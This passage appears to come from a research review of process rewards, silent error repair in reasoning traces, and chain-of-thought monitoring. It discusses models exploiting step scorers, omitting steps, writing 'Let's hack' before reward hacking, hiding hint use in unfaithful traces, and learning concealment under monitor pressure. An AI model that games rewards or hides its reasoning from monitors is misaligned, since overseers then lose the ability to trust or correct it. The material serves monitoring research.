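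The rubric-trained model did better on all four test sets. The largest gain came on AIME 2024, where Verified Pass@1024 rose from 26.7% to 62.6%, or from about 8 to 19 of the 30 problems. This measure uses the same idea as Wen and colleagues' CoT-Pass@K, with 1,024 attempts and Gemini as the judge. The ordinary Pass@1024, which ignores the steps, also rose, from 57.9% to 83.9%. Much of the improvement therefore came from reaching the right answer on more problems, and the gap between the two measures narrowed by about 10 points.

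The judge's leniency doesn't explain the rubric-trained model's gain. When people checked Gemini's verdicts, they found that it had accepted 8 of the outcome-trained model's 152 flawed solutions but only 1 of the rubric-trained model's 153, so its leniency favoured the outcome-trained model. Gemini more often made the opposite error, rejecting 93 of the 555 solutions that people considered sound.

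The human labels from the same check also allow a comparison of trace error rates that the paper doesn't make. People found flaws in 152 of 403 correct answers from the outcome-trained model (38%) and in 153 of 457 from the rubric-trained model (33%). If these samples are representative, the rubric reward produced more solutions with sound reasoning but about as many with flaws, and the difference in error rates could easily be chance.

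That is a much smaller change than the paper reports for Miracle Steps, which fell by 71%, from 175 to 50. Mang and colleagues counted only solutions that Gemini had not given full marks under the rubric, because they reasoned that a rubric reward can't fix flaws that the rubric misses. But one of the two models had been trained to earn full marks, so this unusual exclusion probably removed more of its flawed solutions than of the other's. The 71% figure therefore probably overstates the reduction, though the true reduction may still be large.

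The effect on silent repair is even less clear, because not every kind of flaw became rarer. Cases of outcome irrelevance rose from 67 to 118. Mang and colleagues attribute this to longer, more detailed solutions, which offer more chances for a small slip, and they print an example. The problem concerns a transformation that takes a point (x, y) to (−x, 2 − y). The rubric-trained model proves that applying it twice returns every point to where it started, and gets the right answer. It then checks the result one application at a time:

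| Application | Correct point | Model's point |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd | (−7, −1) | (−7, −1) |
| 3rd | (7, 3) | (7, 1) |
| 4th | (−7, −1) | (−7, −1) |

The third point is wrong. Applying the transformation to (7, 1) gives (−7, 1), but the model writes the correct (−7, −1) and marks the check as passed. The paper treats this as a harmless calculation error, and the answer already had a valid proof. But the model went from a wrong value back to the right one without comment, and the check would have failed if it had carried the error forward. Rewarding the quality of a solution can therefore make the main argument sound and still leave silent repairs in the details.

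Mang and colleagues also acknowledge that their comparison changes two things at once. The outcome reward uses only the final answer, whereas the rubric reward both scores the steps and passes on knowledge from Gemini, a much stronger model. Separating the two effects would require training on Gemini's direct scores without a rubric, which they considered too expensive.

### Penalising flawed right answers

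A less drastic option is to keep the outcome reward but reduce it when a right answer has a flawed trace. Ding and colleagues tried this with a method called FAPO, after seeing right answers with flawed traces persist throughout outcome-only training. FAPO gives a reward of 1 to a right answer with a sound trace, 0 to a right answer with a flawed trace, and −1 to a wrong answer.

GRPO compares each attempt with the others in its group, so a right answer with flawed reasoning has a positive advantage if wrong answers outnumber soundly reasoned ones, and a negative advantage once soundly reasoned ones are in the majority. The table compares two groups of eight attempts. Each group includes one silent repair that the flaw detector caught.

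| | Hard problem: 1 sound, 1 silent repair, 6 wrong | Easier problem: 4 sound, 1 silent repair, 3 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Silent repair, outcome-only reward | +1.73 | +0.77 |
| Silent repair, FAPO | +0.90 | −0.13 |
| Sound solution, FAPO | +2.33 | +0.94 |
| Wrong answer, FAPO | −0.54 | −1.21 |

The easier group matches the eight attempts at Janet's problem, if the acknowledged correction counts as sound. There, FAPO turns a clear reward for the silent repair into a slight penalty. On the hard problem, it still encourages the silent repair, though less than the sound solution. Ding and colleagues intended this because they see flawed solutions as useful early in learning. In a preliminary run that treated flawed solutions as wrong answers from the start, the model improved more slowly at first than with the ordinary reward but ended up more accurate.

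FAPO reduced the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning and raised accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, while adding less than 20% to training time. Qwen3-32B judged which answers had flawed reasoning and had also labelled the flaw detector's training data, so the measured reduction could partly reflect agreement between the detector and Qwen3-32B. A manual check also found a reduction.

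This is among the closest training evidence on whether it matters that correct answers earn the same reward when their reasoning is flawed. Removing that equal reward made flawed traces rarer, which suggests that outcome-only training had helped sustain them. But Ding and colleagues again measured whether steps were sound, and most of the flaws they describe are guesses and skipped steps rather than silently repaired errors. Responses also became shorter, which they interpret as less reliance on self-correction. If so, acknowledged corrections may have declined along with silent ones.

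This method depends on an accurate detector. Ding and colleagues found that many existing models are overcritical, flagging minor issues such as unsimplified fractions, so they trained a 4-billion-parameter model to detect errors. *ContextRL* (2026) applies a similar review to models that work with images. In one example, a model picks the right option, but its response says that two magnets attract each other when the picture shows like poles facing. The review step gives this response a negative score.

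In formal logic, a program can check the argument as well as the answer. *VeriLogic* (2026) rewards the verdict and the proof separately, so a model that correctly calls a statement true but gives a proof that fails earns credit only for the verdict. Few problems outside logic and formal mathematics come with proofs that a program can check.

### What happens when models exploit step scores

Step scores can also make traces worse. In another experiment, Ding and colleagues rewarded the proportion of correct steps before the first detected error. The model learned to write only high-confidence steps and skip the rest. Accuracy improved at first and then stalled. Skipping uncertain steps leaves few visible errors, so a falling count of flawed steps doesn't always mean the reasoning has improved.

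*Checking the Checkers* gives the general reason. A model can't learn to exploit random mistakes in a reward, but it can learn to trigger systematic ones. A process reward model that always gives high scores to a certain style of step can be exploited this way.

In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to maximise the product of a process reward model's step scores, without checking the answer. It solved 31% of GSM8K problems, compared with 71% for the same model trained with an outcome-only reward. On a set of especially hard problems, the step scores rose while the share of correct answers stayed flat. In the same experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, the gap nearly disappeared, with 92.0% on GSM8K for the step-score reward and 92.3% for the outcome-only reward.

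VeriGate uses the process reward model only when every attempt in a group is wrong and GRPO has no signal to learn from. Each step then gets credit for its own score and for the scores of the steps after it. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, VeriGate is identical to ordinary GRPO, so the silent repair in the example of Janet's eggs would still get its full +0.77.

VeriGate therefore addresses sparse rewards but leaves in place the incentive to reach right answers through flawed reasoning. Its main results concern accuracy, with reported average improvements of about 20% and 12% for the two model sizes. These figures average the relative gains across six test sets. Average accuracy rose by about 3 and 1.6 percentage points. The larger model's biggest relative gain was 50% on AIME 2024, where the number of solved problems rose from two to three.

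Agrawal and colleagues also claim that VeriGate produces better reasoning than outcome-only GRPO. As evidence, they report that VeriGate's traces averaged 0.14 when scored by a second process reward model not used in training, compared with 0.03 for traces from the model trained on step scores alone. But this comparison doesn't include a model trained with an outcome-only reward, and it uses problems where fewer than 2% of the answers were right, so it has almost no bearing on right answers with flawed traces.

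Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, compared the two kinds of reward more directly. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K with GRPO, using a process reward equal to the share of steps whose calculations match those in the reference solution. They measured accuracy on the full test set and trace quality on 45 problems.

| Reward | Accuracy | Valid traces | Steps matching the reference |
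|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.1% | 56% | 79% |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% | 77% |
| Process only | 63.7% | 22% | 64% |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 60% | 84% |

In the paper's table, the process-only model was the most accurate but had the fewest valid traces, 10 of 45 compared with 18 of 45 for the outcome-only model. Its solutions were also much longer than the reference solutions, with repeated steps and contradictions. The summary at the start of the paper says the process reward improved both accuracy and step validity, but the table contradicts the claim about validity.

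A likely reason is that this reward measures whether the right numbers appear, not whether the steps fit together. A model can score well by producing the expected calculations in a muddled order.

The study can't show whether silent repair became more common. The measure it calls CoT-Pass@1 is plain answer accuracy and doesn't require a sound trace. Its measure of valid traces includes both right and wrong answers, so an invalid trace may just be a failed solution. Palandye and colleagues also trained each model only once, so a difference of eight problems out of 45 could shrink or disappear in a second run.

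## How process rewards score an error that is later repaired

Process supervision covers several scoring rules, which can give the same step opposite scores. Some treat every step after a mistake as wrong, while others accept the mistake itself if the model usually recovers from it. Most of them give a silent repair and an acknowledged correction the same score.

Suppose a model solves Janet's problem like this:

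1. Janet has 16 eggs.
2. She uses 3 + 4 = 6 of them.
3. That leaves 16 − 6 = 10 to sell.
4. She uses 7, so 16 − 7 = 9 are left.
5. She earns 9 × 2 = 18 dollars.

Step 2 contains the error, and step 4 silently repairs it. In the acknowledged version, step 4 begins "Wait, 3 + 4 is 7, not 6" and nothing else changes. The table shows how five rules would score the two versions, with one number per step except in the last row.

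| Rule | Silent repair | Acknowledged correction |
|---|---|---|
| Everything after the first error is wrong | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Share of continuations that reach the right answer | 1, 0.75, 0.63, 1, 1 | 1, 0.75, 0.63, 1, 1 |
| Whether any continuation reaches the right answer | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Whether the trace is free of unresolved errors | 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 |
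| One grade for the whole argument | 0.5 | 0.5 or 1 |

The second row assumes that the model continues the solution 16 times from each step, and that 12 of the continuations from step 2 and 10 of those from step 3 recover. The last row is an estimate, because the grading instructions it relies on don't cover errors that the solution later retracts.

### Everything after the first error

Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* that the human annotators of PRM800K stopped at the first wrong step. Two later methods, PQM and CRM, in effect treat all the steps after it as invalid. This rewards a model for avoiding the slip in step 2, but once the model has made it, nothing it writes can improve the step scores. An honest correction therefore scores no better than saying nothing about the error. If developers also reward the right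 answer, recovering from the error increases the total reward, but by the same amount whether or not the model admits the error.

The rule suited earlier models. Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, note that models writing short solutions don't reflect on their work, so one mistake usually makes the later steps wrong too. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) still treated labels up to the first error as enough to train a step scorer.

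Many tests of step scorers measure only whether the scorer can find the first error. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) lists several, including MR-GSM8K and BIG-Bench Mistake, and ProcessBench is another. A scorer can do well on all of them without being able to recognise a correction.

### Counting successful continuations

Human labels are expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, proposed a Monte Carlo method, meaning one that estimates a quantity by random sampling. To label a step, a second model, the completer, finishes the solution from that point several times, and a program checks the answers. The soft label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer:

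$$\text{soft label} = \frac{\text{continuations with the right answer}}{\text{all continuations}}$$

A step's hard label is 1 if at least one continuation from it reaches the correct answer and 0 otherwise. According to Zhang and colleagues, two later open step scorers from the RLHFlow project adopted the same approach.

*Math-Shepherd* defines a good step as one with the potential to lead to the right answer. If 12 of the completer's 16 continuations from the step 3 + 4 = 6 recover and reach that answer, the step is labelled 0.75, which makes it fairly good by this definition. If developers relabelled it with a better model that recovered 15 times out of 16, the same wrong sum would score 0.94. As a model gets better at recovering from errors, step scores computed this way therefore put less pressure on it to reason soundly, and the same is true of an outcome-only reward.

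Hard labels are more lenient still. If a completer recovers from an error only 10% of the time, the chance that the wrong step gets a 1 is 34% with four continuations, 57% with eight and 99.9% with 64. *Math-Shepherd* found a similar pattern when it compared its labels with human judgements of 160 steps from GSM8K. The hard labels were 86% accurate with four continuations and became less accurate with more, which the paper attributes to false positives. The soft labels kept getting closer to the human ones as the number of continuations grew, as one would expect if the completers, which were models from 2023, seldom recovered from a wrong step. *Math-Shepherd* still trained its scorer on hard labels with eight continuations, because these were easier to use and the two kinds of label produced equally good scorers.

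They also found that a completer gave better labels if it had been trained on the problems it was labelling, and concluded that models should see the questions in advance. This makes sense if the main risk is that a completer fails to finish a correct solution. But a completer that remembers the answer can also reach it from a wrong step, which makes the label weak evidence of whether the step is correct.

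*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* uses Monte Carlo labels to search for the first error in a solution. It samples continuations from the middle of the solution. If none reaches the correct answer, it searches the first half, and otherwise it searches the second half. The search can therefore miss an early error that the model sometimes repairs.

The method can also give a correct step a zero if the problem is too hard for the completer to finish. Yang and colleagues labelled 1,000 solutions with two completers, based on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The labels matched on only 79% of the steps, and they matched less often on longer solutions.

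If the aim is accuracy, giving a high score to an error that the model reliably fixes is defensible, because such an error rarely changes the final answer. Reinforcement learning with *Math-Shepherd*'s step scores raised accuracy more than reinforcement learning with an outcome reward model. But a person reading the trace needs to know that a step such as 3 + 4 = 6 is wrong, even if the model usually recovers from it.

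A Monte Carlo score favours an acknowledged correction over a silent one only if the acknowledgement makes the continuations more likely to reach the correct answer. If 14 of 16 continuations succeeded after the silent step 4 and all 16 succeeded after the acknowledged one, the scores would be 0.88 and 1. An outcome-only reward favours acknowledgement under the same condition.

### Tracking breaks and repairs

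Models that write long traces often recover from their mistakes, so Yang and colleagues added two rules for labelling the steps after an error. A step that builds on the mistake is labelled wrong ("error propagation"), and a step that corrects the mistake or starts a new, error-free approach is labelled right ("error cessation"). Both rules apply whether or not the text mentions the mistake. In the example, step 3 is therefore wrong and steps 4 and 5 are right.

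A silent repair might lower the score in one case. If step 4 had been 16 − 6 = 9, the result would be right but the calculation wrong, so a judge could mark the step down. The judge would then have to decide whether 9 × 2 = 18 builds on an error, and the rules don't settle that.

Yang and colleagues had a language model apply the rules, then trained a 7-billion-parameter scorer on 1.7 million samples. When it chose among 64 solutions to each MATH500 problem, 81.6% of its choices were correct, compared with 77.8% for the next-best scorer. On AIME 2024 it tied for first place. When a version of it and a Monte Carlo scorer were trained on the same solutions, they reached 78.6% and 76.0% on MATH500, respectively. These figures measure how often the chosen answer is correct, so they don't show whether errors were acknowledged more openly in the chosen traces.

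Gan and colleagues turned the idea into a probability model. After each step, the reasoning is either valid or contains an unresolved error. Their scorer predicts a break probability b, the chance that a step introduces an error into valid reasoning, and a repair probability ρ, the chance that it resolves or supersedes an earlier one. The probability g that the reasoning is valid after step t is then

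$$g_t = g_{t-1}(1-b_t) + (1-g_{t-1})\,\rho_t$$

Suppose the scorer gives step 2 a break probability of 0.9 and step 4 a repair probability of 0.8, and all other break and repair probabilities are zero. The scores for the five steps are then 1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.82 and 0.82. If the repair probability ρ is always zero, the score stays at 0.1 after step 2, which is close to treating everything after the first error as wrong.

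Gan and colleagues tested that restricted version. Removing the allowance for repair lowered the average accuracy of best-of-N selection from 74.4% to 73.6%, and of a search guided by step scores from 72.2% to 68.9%. Scores on ProcessBench fell by 1.3 points, and accuracy after reinforcement learning fell by 2.2 points. So allowing for repair seems to help a little.

It's less clear that the scorer learns to recognise repairs from the text. The human labels come from PRM800K, which stops at the first error, so it contains few repairs. Most of what the scorer learns about repairs must come from the rest of its training data, which records only whether the answer is right. When a trace with a suspected error ends in the right answer, training can raise g by increasing the repair probability of step 4 or by lowering the break probability of step 2. The second treats 3 + 4 = 6 as less of an error,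 and Monte Carlo labels go wrong in the same way. Gan and colleagues reduce the problem by using human step labels and filtering the answer data. Without the human labels, the ProcessBench score dropped from 65.8 to 56.2.

As a check, they had Qwen3-32B judge about 10,000 pairs of steps. The predicted repair probability was generally higher where the judge identified a repair, but they didn't separate silent repairs from acknowledged ones. A trained scorer might well find acknowledged repairs easier to detect, because a phrase like "Wait, 3 + 4 is 7" makes the correction explicit. Acknowledged repairs would then have a small advantage, even though the definition of repair doesn't require acknowledgement.

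The reinforcement learning results provide little evidence about repaired errors, because the method, like VeriGate, uses step scores only when every attempt at a problem fails. Its average accuracy was 65.4%, compared with 63.0% for plain GRPO, but the whole gain came from AIME, where accuracy rose from 23.3% to 38.9%. On the other five test sets, its average was slightly lower than GRPO's.

### Grading the whole argument

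In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to grade a mathematical proof as a whole instead of scoring its steps. The grade is 1 if the proof is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if its logic is sound overall but it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. They then used this grade as the reward for a model that writes proofs.

Janet's solution with the silent repair would probably get 0.5, since the argument works but contains a wrong sum and a stray 10. A grader could give the acknowledged version the same mark for containing an error, or full marks for retracting it. The surest way to get a 1 is to delete steps 2 and 3 before handing in the solution. Readers of a mathematical proof want such steps removed, since nobody expects a published proof to include the author's mistakes.

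The same project comes closest to rewarding acknowledgement itself. Shao and colleagues had noticed that when a model wrote a proof and assessed it in one go, it tended to declare the proof correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. So they required the model to follow each proof with a self-evaluation that goes through the key or doubtful steps and ends in a grade. The reward is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m$$

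Here s is the verifier's grade for the proof and s′ is the grade the model gives itself. The quality score m comes from a further check, which Shao and colleagues call meta-verification, of whether the problems named in the self-evaluation exist and justify the grade. If an accurate self-evaluation gets m = 1 and an inaccurate one gets m = 0, the rewards are:

| Proof | Self-evaluation | Reward |
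|---|---|---|
| Sound | Finds no errors | 1.00 |
| Sound | Invents a minor error | 0.76 |
| Minor error | Admits it | 0.62 |
| Minor error | Claims the proof is sound | 0.38 |
| Fatal error | Admits it | 0.24 |
| Fatal error | Claims the proof is sound | 0.00 |

Admitting an error is always worth 0.24 more than denying it, but never as much as fixing it. This order matters because a model could easily exploit a simple bonus for every acknowledged correction by making a mistake on purpose and then correcting it. With a bonus of 0.1, the staged correction would earn 1.1, while a clean solution would earn only 1.

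The check on the self-evaluation closes another loophole, because a verifier rewarded only for the right grade can correctly give a flawed proof 0.5 but justify it with problems that don't exist. When Shao and colleagues added meta-verification to the verifier's training, the average quality score of its analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 without making its grades less accurate. The meta-verifier assigned those quality scores, so they aren't independent evidence.

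Human experts gave the finished model 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam. On problems it couldn't fully solve, it typically identified the real gaps in its proofs. When it used its own grades to choose the best of 32 proofs, its choices scored well above average. These are encouraging signs that a reward can make a model more candid about its work, but Shao and colleagues don't report how often the model admitted errors or compare it with one trained without the self-evaluation term.

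The admissions also concern errors that remain in the final proof. If the model makes an error and repairs it while thinking, the error does not have to appear in the proof or the self-evaluation, and the reward does not encourage the model to mention it. For silent repairs in the thinking, this method is therefore much like an outcome-only reward that grades a proof instead of a number.

### What step scorers respond to

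A labelling rule defines the right score for a step, but a trained scorer may have learned to respond to something else, such as confident wording or a familiar layout. Yang and colleagues tested three open scorers on two sets of solutions that all ended in the right answer. One set had no wrong steps, and the other had wrong steps that the model later corrected. The table gives the share of solutions that each scorer judged correct.

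| Step scorer | No wrong steps | Wrong steps, later corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

The last row is surprising, because Monte Carlo labels should penalize an error only lightly if a model can repair it. One explanation is that the scorer was trained on short solutions by models that seldom corrected themselves, so it treats "wait" and backtracking as signs of failure. If so, using it as a reward would discourage open correction, even though the labelling rule doesn't require that. Yang and colleagues didn't test silent repairs separately, so the scorer may also give low scores to any solution that contains an error.

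The scorers made different mistakes on single steps. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 97% of the correct steps, but more than a third of the steps it accepted were wrong. The *Math-Shepherd* scorer accepted only 38% of the correct steps. Yang and colleagues' scorer was better balanced, but it had an advantage because the test labels followed their rules.

Mang and colleagues argue that step scorers are too generic to catch subtle fallacies. Their argument fits the training experiments in which models exploited step scores, but it doesn't show that the scorers reward fluency instead of validity. Testing that would require pairs of steps in which the smoother one is invalid. PRMBench, a benchmark described in *Sailing by the Stars*, partly tests this by having a language model plant errors in existing solutions, which people then check. The edited steps should read about as well as the originals,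 so a scorer that relied on style could not easily distinguish them.

### Rewarding the trace or monitoring it

A more basic problem with all of these rules is that they score only the text. Suppose the model leaves out steps 2 and 3 and writes only that Janet has 16 eggs, uses 7, sells 9 and earns 18 dollars. This version gets full marks under every rule in the first table, whether the model has learned to add correctly or still goes wrong internally, recovers, and writes down only the result. Ding and colleagues' model, which learned to skip steps it was unsure of, shows that training can produce this kind of omission.

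The tidy trace could be worse than the messy one for someone monitoring the model, because a stray 3 + 4 = 6 at least shows that something went wrong. The stakes are higher if the monitor is looking for misconduct instead of bad arithmetic. Researchers have found that training a model against a trace monitor can teach it to conceal the behaviour the monitor looks for.

OpenAI favors monitoring reasoning traces over grading them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and set out initial guidelines. One guideline, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports, is that automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, so that the model doesn't learn to evade monitoring. The guidelines cover reinforcement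 learning but not deployment, and OpenAI expects them to change. They show what one developer considers prudent, but aren't experimental evidence that hiding traces from graders works.

The argument for this policy is that the model has no incentive to make its trace look good if the trace isn't rewarded. It may then write down mistakes, doubts and bad intentions that it would learn to leave out if they lowered its reward. The drawback is that silent repairs in the thinking go unpenalised, as they do under any outcome-only reward.

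People who favour rewarding the trace can reply that unrewarded text isn't necessarily informative. Under an outcome-only reward, Yu and colleagues' models sometimes ended up writing empty plans, which are no use to a monitor. Checking arithmetic also differs from penalising a model for writing that it intends to cheat. That distinction is reasonable, but it may not hold up in training. A scorer built from a language model could mark down a suspicious remark as well as a bad sum, and a model that learns to write for the scorer in mathematics might do the same in other tasks.

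The severity of the conflict depends partly on whether the model needs the written trace to reach the right answer. If it can do Janet's sums without writing them down, it can tidy the text without losing accuracy. On a long calculation that it can't do internally, leaving out steps would lead to more wrong answers, so making fewer errors may be the easier way to get good step scores. Step rewards should therefore be safest on hard problems, although judges also make the most mistakes on those problems.

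Some methods avoid part of the conflict. Shao and colleagues grade the finished proof and the self-evaluation, so the thinking before them is under no direct pressure. But the same network writes both, so habits learned in the proof could carry over to the thinking. Developers can also use a step scorer only to choose among finished solutions, as Uesato and colleagues did at test time. This doesn't change the model, so it can't teach the model to hide anything, but the pressure returns if developers then train on the chosen solutions. Finally, developers can teach good traces by example before reinforcement learning starts and leave traces unscored after that, as Yu and colleagues did with worked solutions.

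## What silent repair means for people who monitor traces

A monitor who sees 3 + 4 = 6 in a trace expects a wrong answer, and one who sees a plan to delete a failing test expects the test to be deleted. This inference fails if the model doesn't act on the error or plan it wrote, as in silent repair. It also fails if the text looks sound but leaves out whatever determined the model's behaviour.

Many researchers already rely on traces this way. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that build on reasoning traces treat the trace as a way to interpret the model. Of the 27 papers on autonomous systems, 17 do.

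### What a visible error predicts

Jia and Mu's insertion rates show how much a monitor can infer from one visible error. Suppose a monitor reads 1,000 Gemma traces with inserted errors from each problem set and interrupts them all.

| Problems | End wrong | End right | Interruptions per wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 39 | 961 | 26 |
| MMLU | 223 | 777 | 4.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 409 | 591 | 2.4 |

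On GSM8K, the monitor would raise 961 false alarms to catch 39 failures, so an error in the trace is almost no help in predicting whether the answer is wrong. On BIG-Bench Hard, the answer is still more likely to be right than wrong, but the risk is high enough to justify a check if a wrong answer would have serious consequences. The figure of 409 is probably too high because of scoring mistakes, and the small sample that people relabelled suggests about 240.

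An average for a whole benchmark can also mislead. Within BIG-Bench Hard, the propagation rate ranged from 16.2% on a sarcasm task to 96.8% on recognising geometric shapes, though scoring mistakes may account for part of that range. People who monitor traces also need different rules for different models. On MMLU, 628 of 1,000 Llama traces with an inserted error would end in a wrong answer, compared with 27 for the DeepSeek distill, so a visible error is a much better reason to expect failure from Llama than from the distill.

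### Errors the model makes itself

These rates describe errors that researchers inserted into problems the model had just solved. A model's own errors are a much stronger sign that the final answer is wrong. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that on MATH-500, thinking models reached the right answer in 40.8% of traces with at least one detected failure, and ordinary instruction-tuned models did so in 17.8%. In traces with no detected failure, both kinds of model were right 96% to 99% of the time.

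The contrast may be exaggerated, because a detector could find faults more easily in traces that end in a wrong answer. If it missed a silent repair, it would also count that trace as having no failures. But Phan and colleagues saw the same contrast on GSM8K, where the R1 distills recovered far less often from their own errors than from inserted ones.

A model's own error is partly a sign that the problem is too hard for it, so the answer might have been wrong even without the error. People who monitor traces can still use these errors to predict failure. If they want to prevent failure by correcting the step, the insertion rates are more relevant, because they need to know how much the step itself contributes to a wrong answer.

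For agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer, a monitor also has to decide how long to wait after an error before stepping in. In *When to Intervene?*, a 2026 study, agents recovered from 659 of their 1,202 errors (54.8%) on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, and from 66 of 201 (32.8%) on web tasks. The median recovery took two steps on OSWorld and three on the web, but the longest took 78 and 48. A monitor that stopped an agent at every error would often interrupt one that was about to recover. Waiting a few steps would avoid many of these interruptions, but it is unsafe if the next step can't be undone, such as a payment.

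An agent's success doesn't show that it corrected its error, either. *SecondChance* (2026) had agents continue from 129 checkpoints, each with an error to correct. In AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, 40 of the 84 continuations that completed the task left the original error in place. On another set of 38 checkpoints, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B passed the task's own test in 14 to 18 runs under every condition, but it corrected no errors when it had no plan to follow.

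If an agent makes a wrong entry in someone's calendar, the entry stays there, unlike a wrong sum in a trace, which does no harm once the model stops using it. A test that checks only whether the agent completed its task can miss the wrong entry, just as an outcome-only reward can miss errors made before the final answer.

### Traces that look sound

The opposite failure is harder to spot because nothing in the text looks questionable. In Anthropic's hint experiments, models often used a hint to choose their answer and then gave other reasons for it.

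The online essay *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* attributes such omissions to the purpose of the trace. Training for right answers favours text that helps to produce them, such as intermediate results, recalled facts and checks. Admitting that a professor suggested option B usually doesn't help, so training doesn't favour it. For the same reason, training doesn't favour mentioning an error that the model can repair without mentioning it.

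On this account, the hint nudges the reasoning throughout instead of determining the answer at the end. A sentence that supports option B might have a 5% chance of appearing without the hint and a 10% chance with it. Over a long trace, many such nudges can lead the model to B by steps that all look reasonable.

The essay tests the idea on a 14-billion-parameter R1 distill. The researchers collected traces that ended in a wrong, hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They cut each trace at successive points, pasted the opening into a prompt without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations from each point. The model gave the hinted answer more often as the pasted opening got longer. The written reasoning therefore influenced the answer and wasn't just a justification for a choice the model had already made.

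This doesn't establish that the hint caused the pressure. The opening of any trace that ends in B should lead towards B, with or without a hint, so the experiment needs a comparison with unhinted traces that reached the same wrong answer. In a further check, which is more persuasive, the sentences that most raised the rate of hinted answers also tended to be those whose wording depended most on the hint.

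Nudged traces are hard to recognise. In informal tests, weaker models found nothing wrong with them, and leading models often accepted the flawed logic even when they could answer the question correctly on their own. A silent repair leaves a mismatch, such as 6 eggs used and 9 left out of 16, but a nudged trace may not. A simple word-count classifier could tell hinted from unhinted traces with 65% to 75% accuracy, which is too low for judging a single trace. It worked partly because hinted traces contained fewer words like "wait" and "maybe".

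The model may sometimes settle on an answer before it writes anything. *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks* presents evidence of this in three model families. The models' activations at the end of each answer option already encode the model's confidence that the option is correct.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava argue that a trace that omits a hint isn't necessarily unfaithful. They call such traces incomplete, because a short text has to leave out most of what goes on in a large network. In some models, other tests of faithfulness accepted more than half of the traces that the hint test had rejected. Their objection to the word "unfaithful" is fair, but an incomplete trace still misleads a monitor if it omits what the monitor was looking for.

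### Why difficult tasks may be easier to monitor

The best reply to these worries is that safety monitors mostly look for intentions rather than slips in arithmetic, and that a model can't carry out a difficult plan without writing much of it down. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, develop this argument in the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They distinguish a model's propensity to think out loud, which training could remove, from the necessity of doing so on tasks it can't manage otherwise. Models about to exploit a flaw in their reward have written "Let's hack" in their traces, but Korbak and colleagues say it's unclear how far such examples reflect propensity or necessity.

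The argument that models must write out some of their reasoning comes from the structure of the transformer. For each token, information passes up through a fixed number of layers. A result computed in a late layer can return to an early one only if the model writes a token and then reads it, so a long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through the text. This doesn't guarantee that people can understand the text, or that all the relevant reasoning appears in it. Korbak and colleagues think that people can usually read it, because models learn from human writing to use words in their ordinary sense.

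Experiments support the argument. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) reports that Emmons and colleagues showed the same year that when a task is hard enough, a model needs the trace to do the computation and so has to reveal its reasoning.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reached a similar conclusion in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B mathematics problems that they had failed in all ten earlier attempts, and added a clue to the answer. If a model then got the answer right, it had almost certainly used the clue. The 131 clues ranged from plain statements of the answer to puzzles, such as an email with a riddle whose solution the model had to increase by 4. METR also estimated how well each model could decode each clue without writing a reasoning trace.

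Some clues were too complex for models to decode without a reasoning trace. In 21,272 traces with such clues, METR found only three that plausibly neither showed the main steps of the decoding nor mentioned the clue. Models did much worse by the stricter standard of admitting that they had used a clue. In one of METR's illustrations, the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". If a model works out 16 and then 23 in its trace but claims that the numbers came from a dream, the trace fails the strict standard but passes the looser one, since a monitor could still see where the answer came from.

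METR then gave another model, o3, each problem, trace and answer, but not the clue, and had it judge whether the trace came from using a clue or from solving the problem. It correctly identified 99.3% of the traces that used a clue and 96.2% of those that didn't. Even when the clues were ones that models could decode without a trace, it detected about 99% of the traces that used them. Expert testers spent 119 hours looking for prompts that would make the traces less revealing, but the result for difficult clues still held.

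Detection may be harder in practice. METR instructed the models to use the clues, and the traces with and without clues came from different kinds of prompt, which could have made them easier to tell apart. A false-alarm rate of 3.8% is also high when the behaviour is rare. If only 10 of 10,000 traces used a clue, o3 would catch nearly all 10 and wrongly flag about 380 others.

The three exceptions in 21,272 traces don't show that silent repair is rare, because METR's looser standard requires only that the main steps appear in the trace. A model could make a mistake while decoding the clue, replace the wrong number without comment and still meet that standard.

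### Whether a monitor can act in time

Jia and Mu draw a more pessimistic conclusion from the same link between difficulty and dependence on the trace. They argue that on easy tasks the model ignores its own reasoning, so the trace carries no signal, while on hard tasks the model follows a wrong step and the error propagates before any monitor can intervene.

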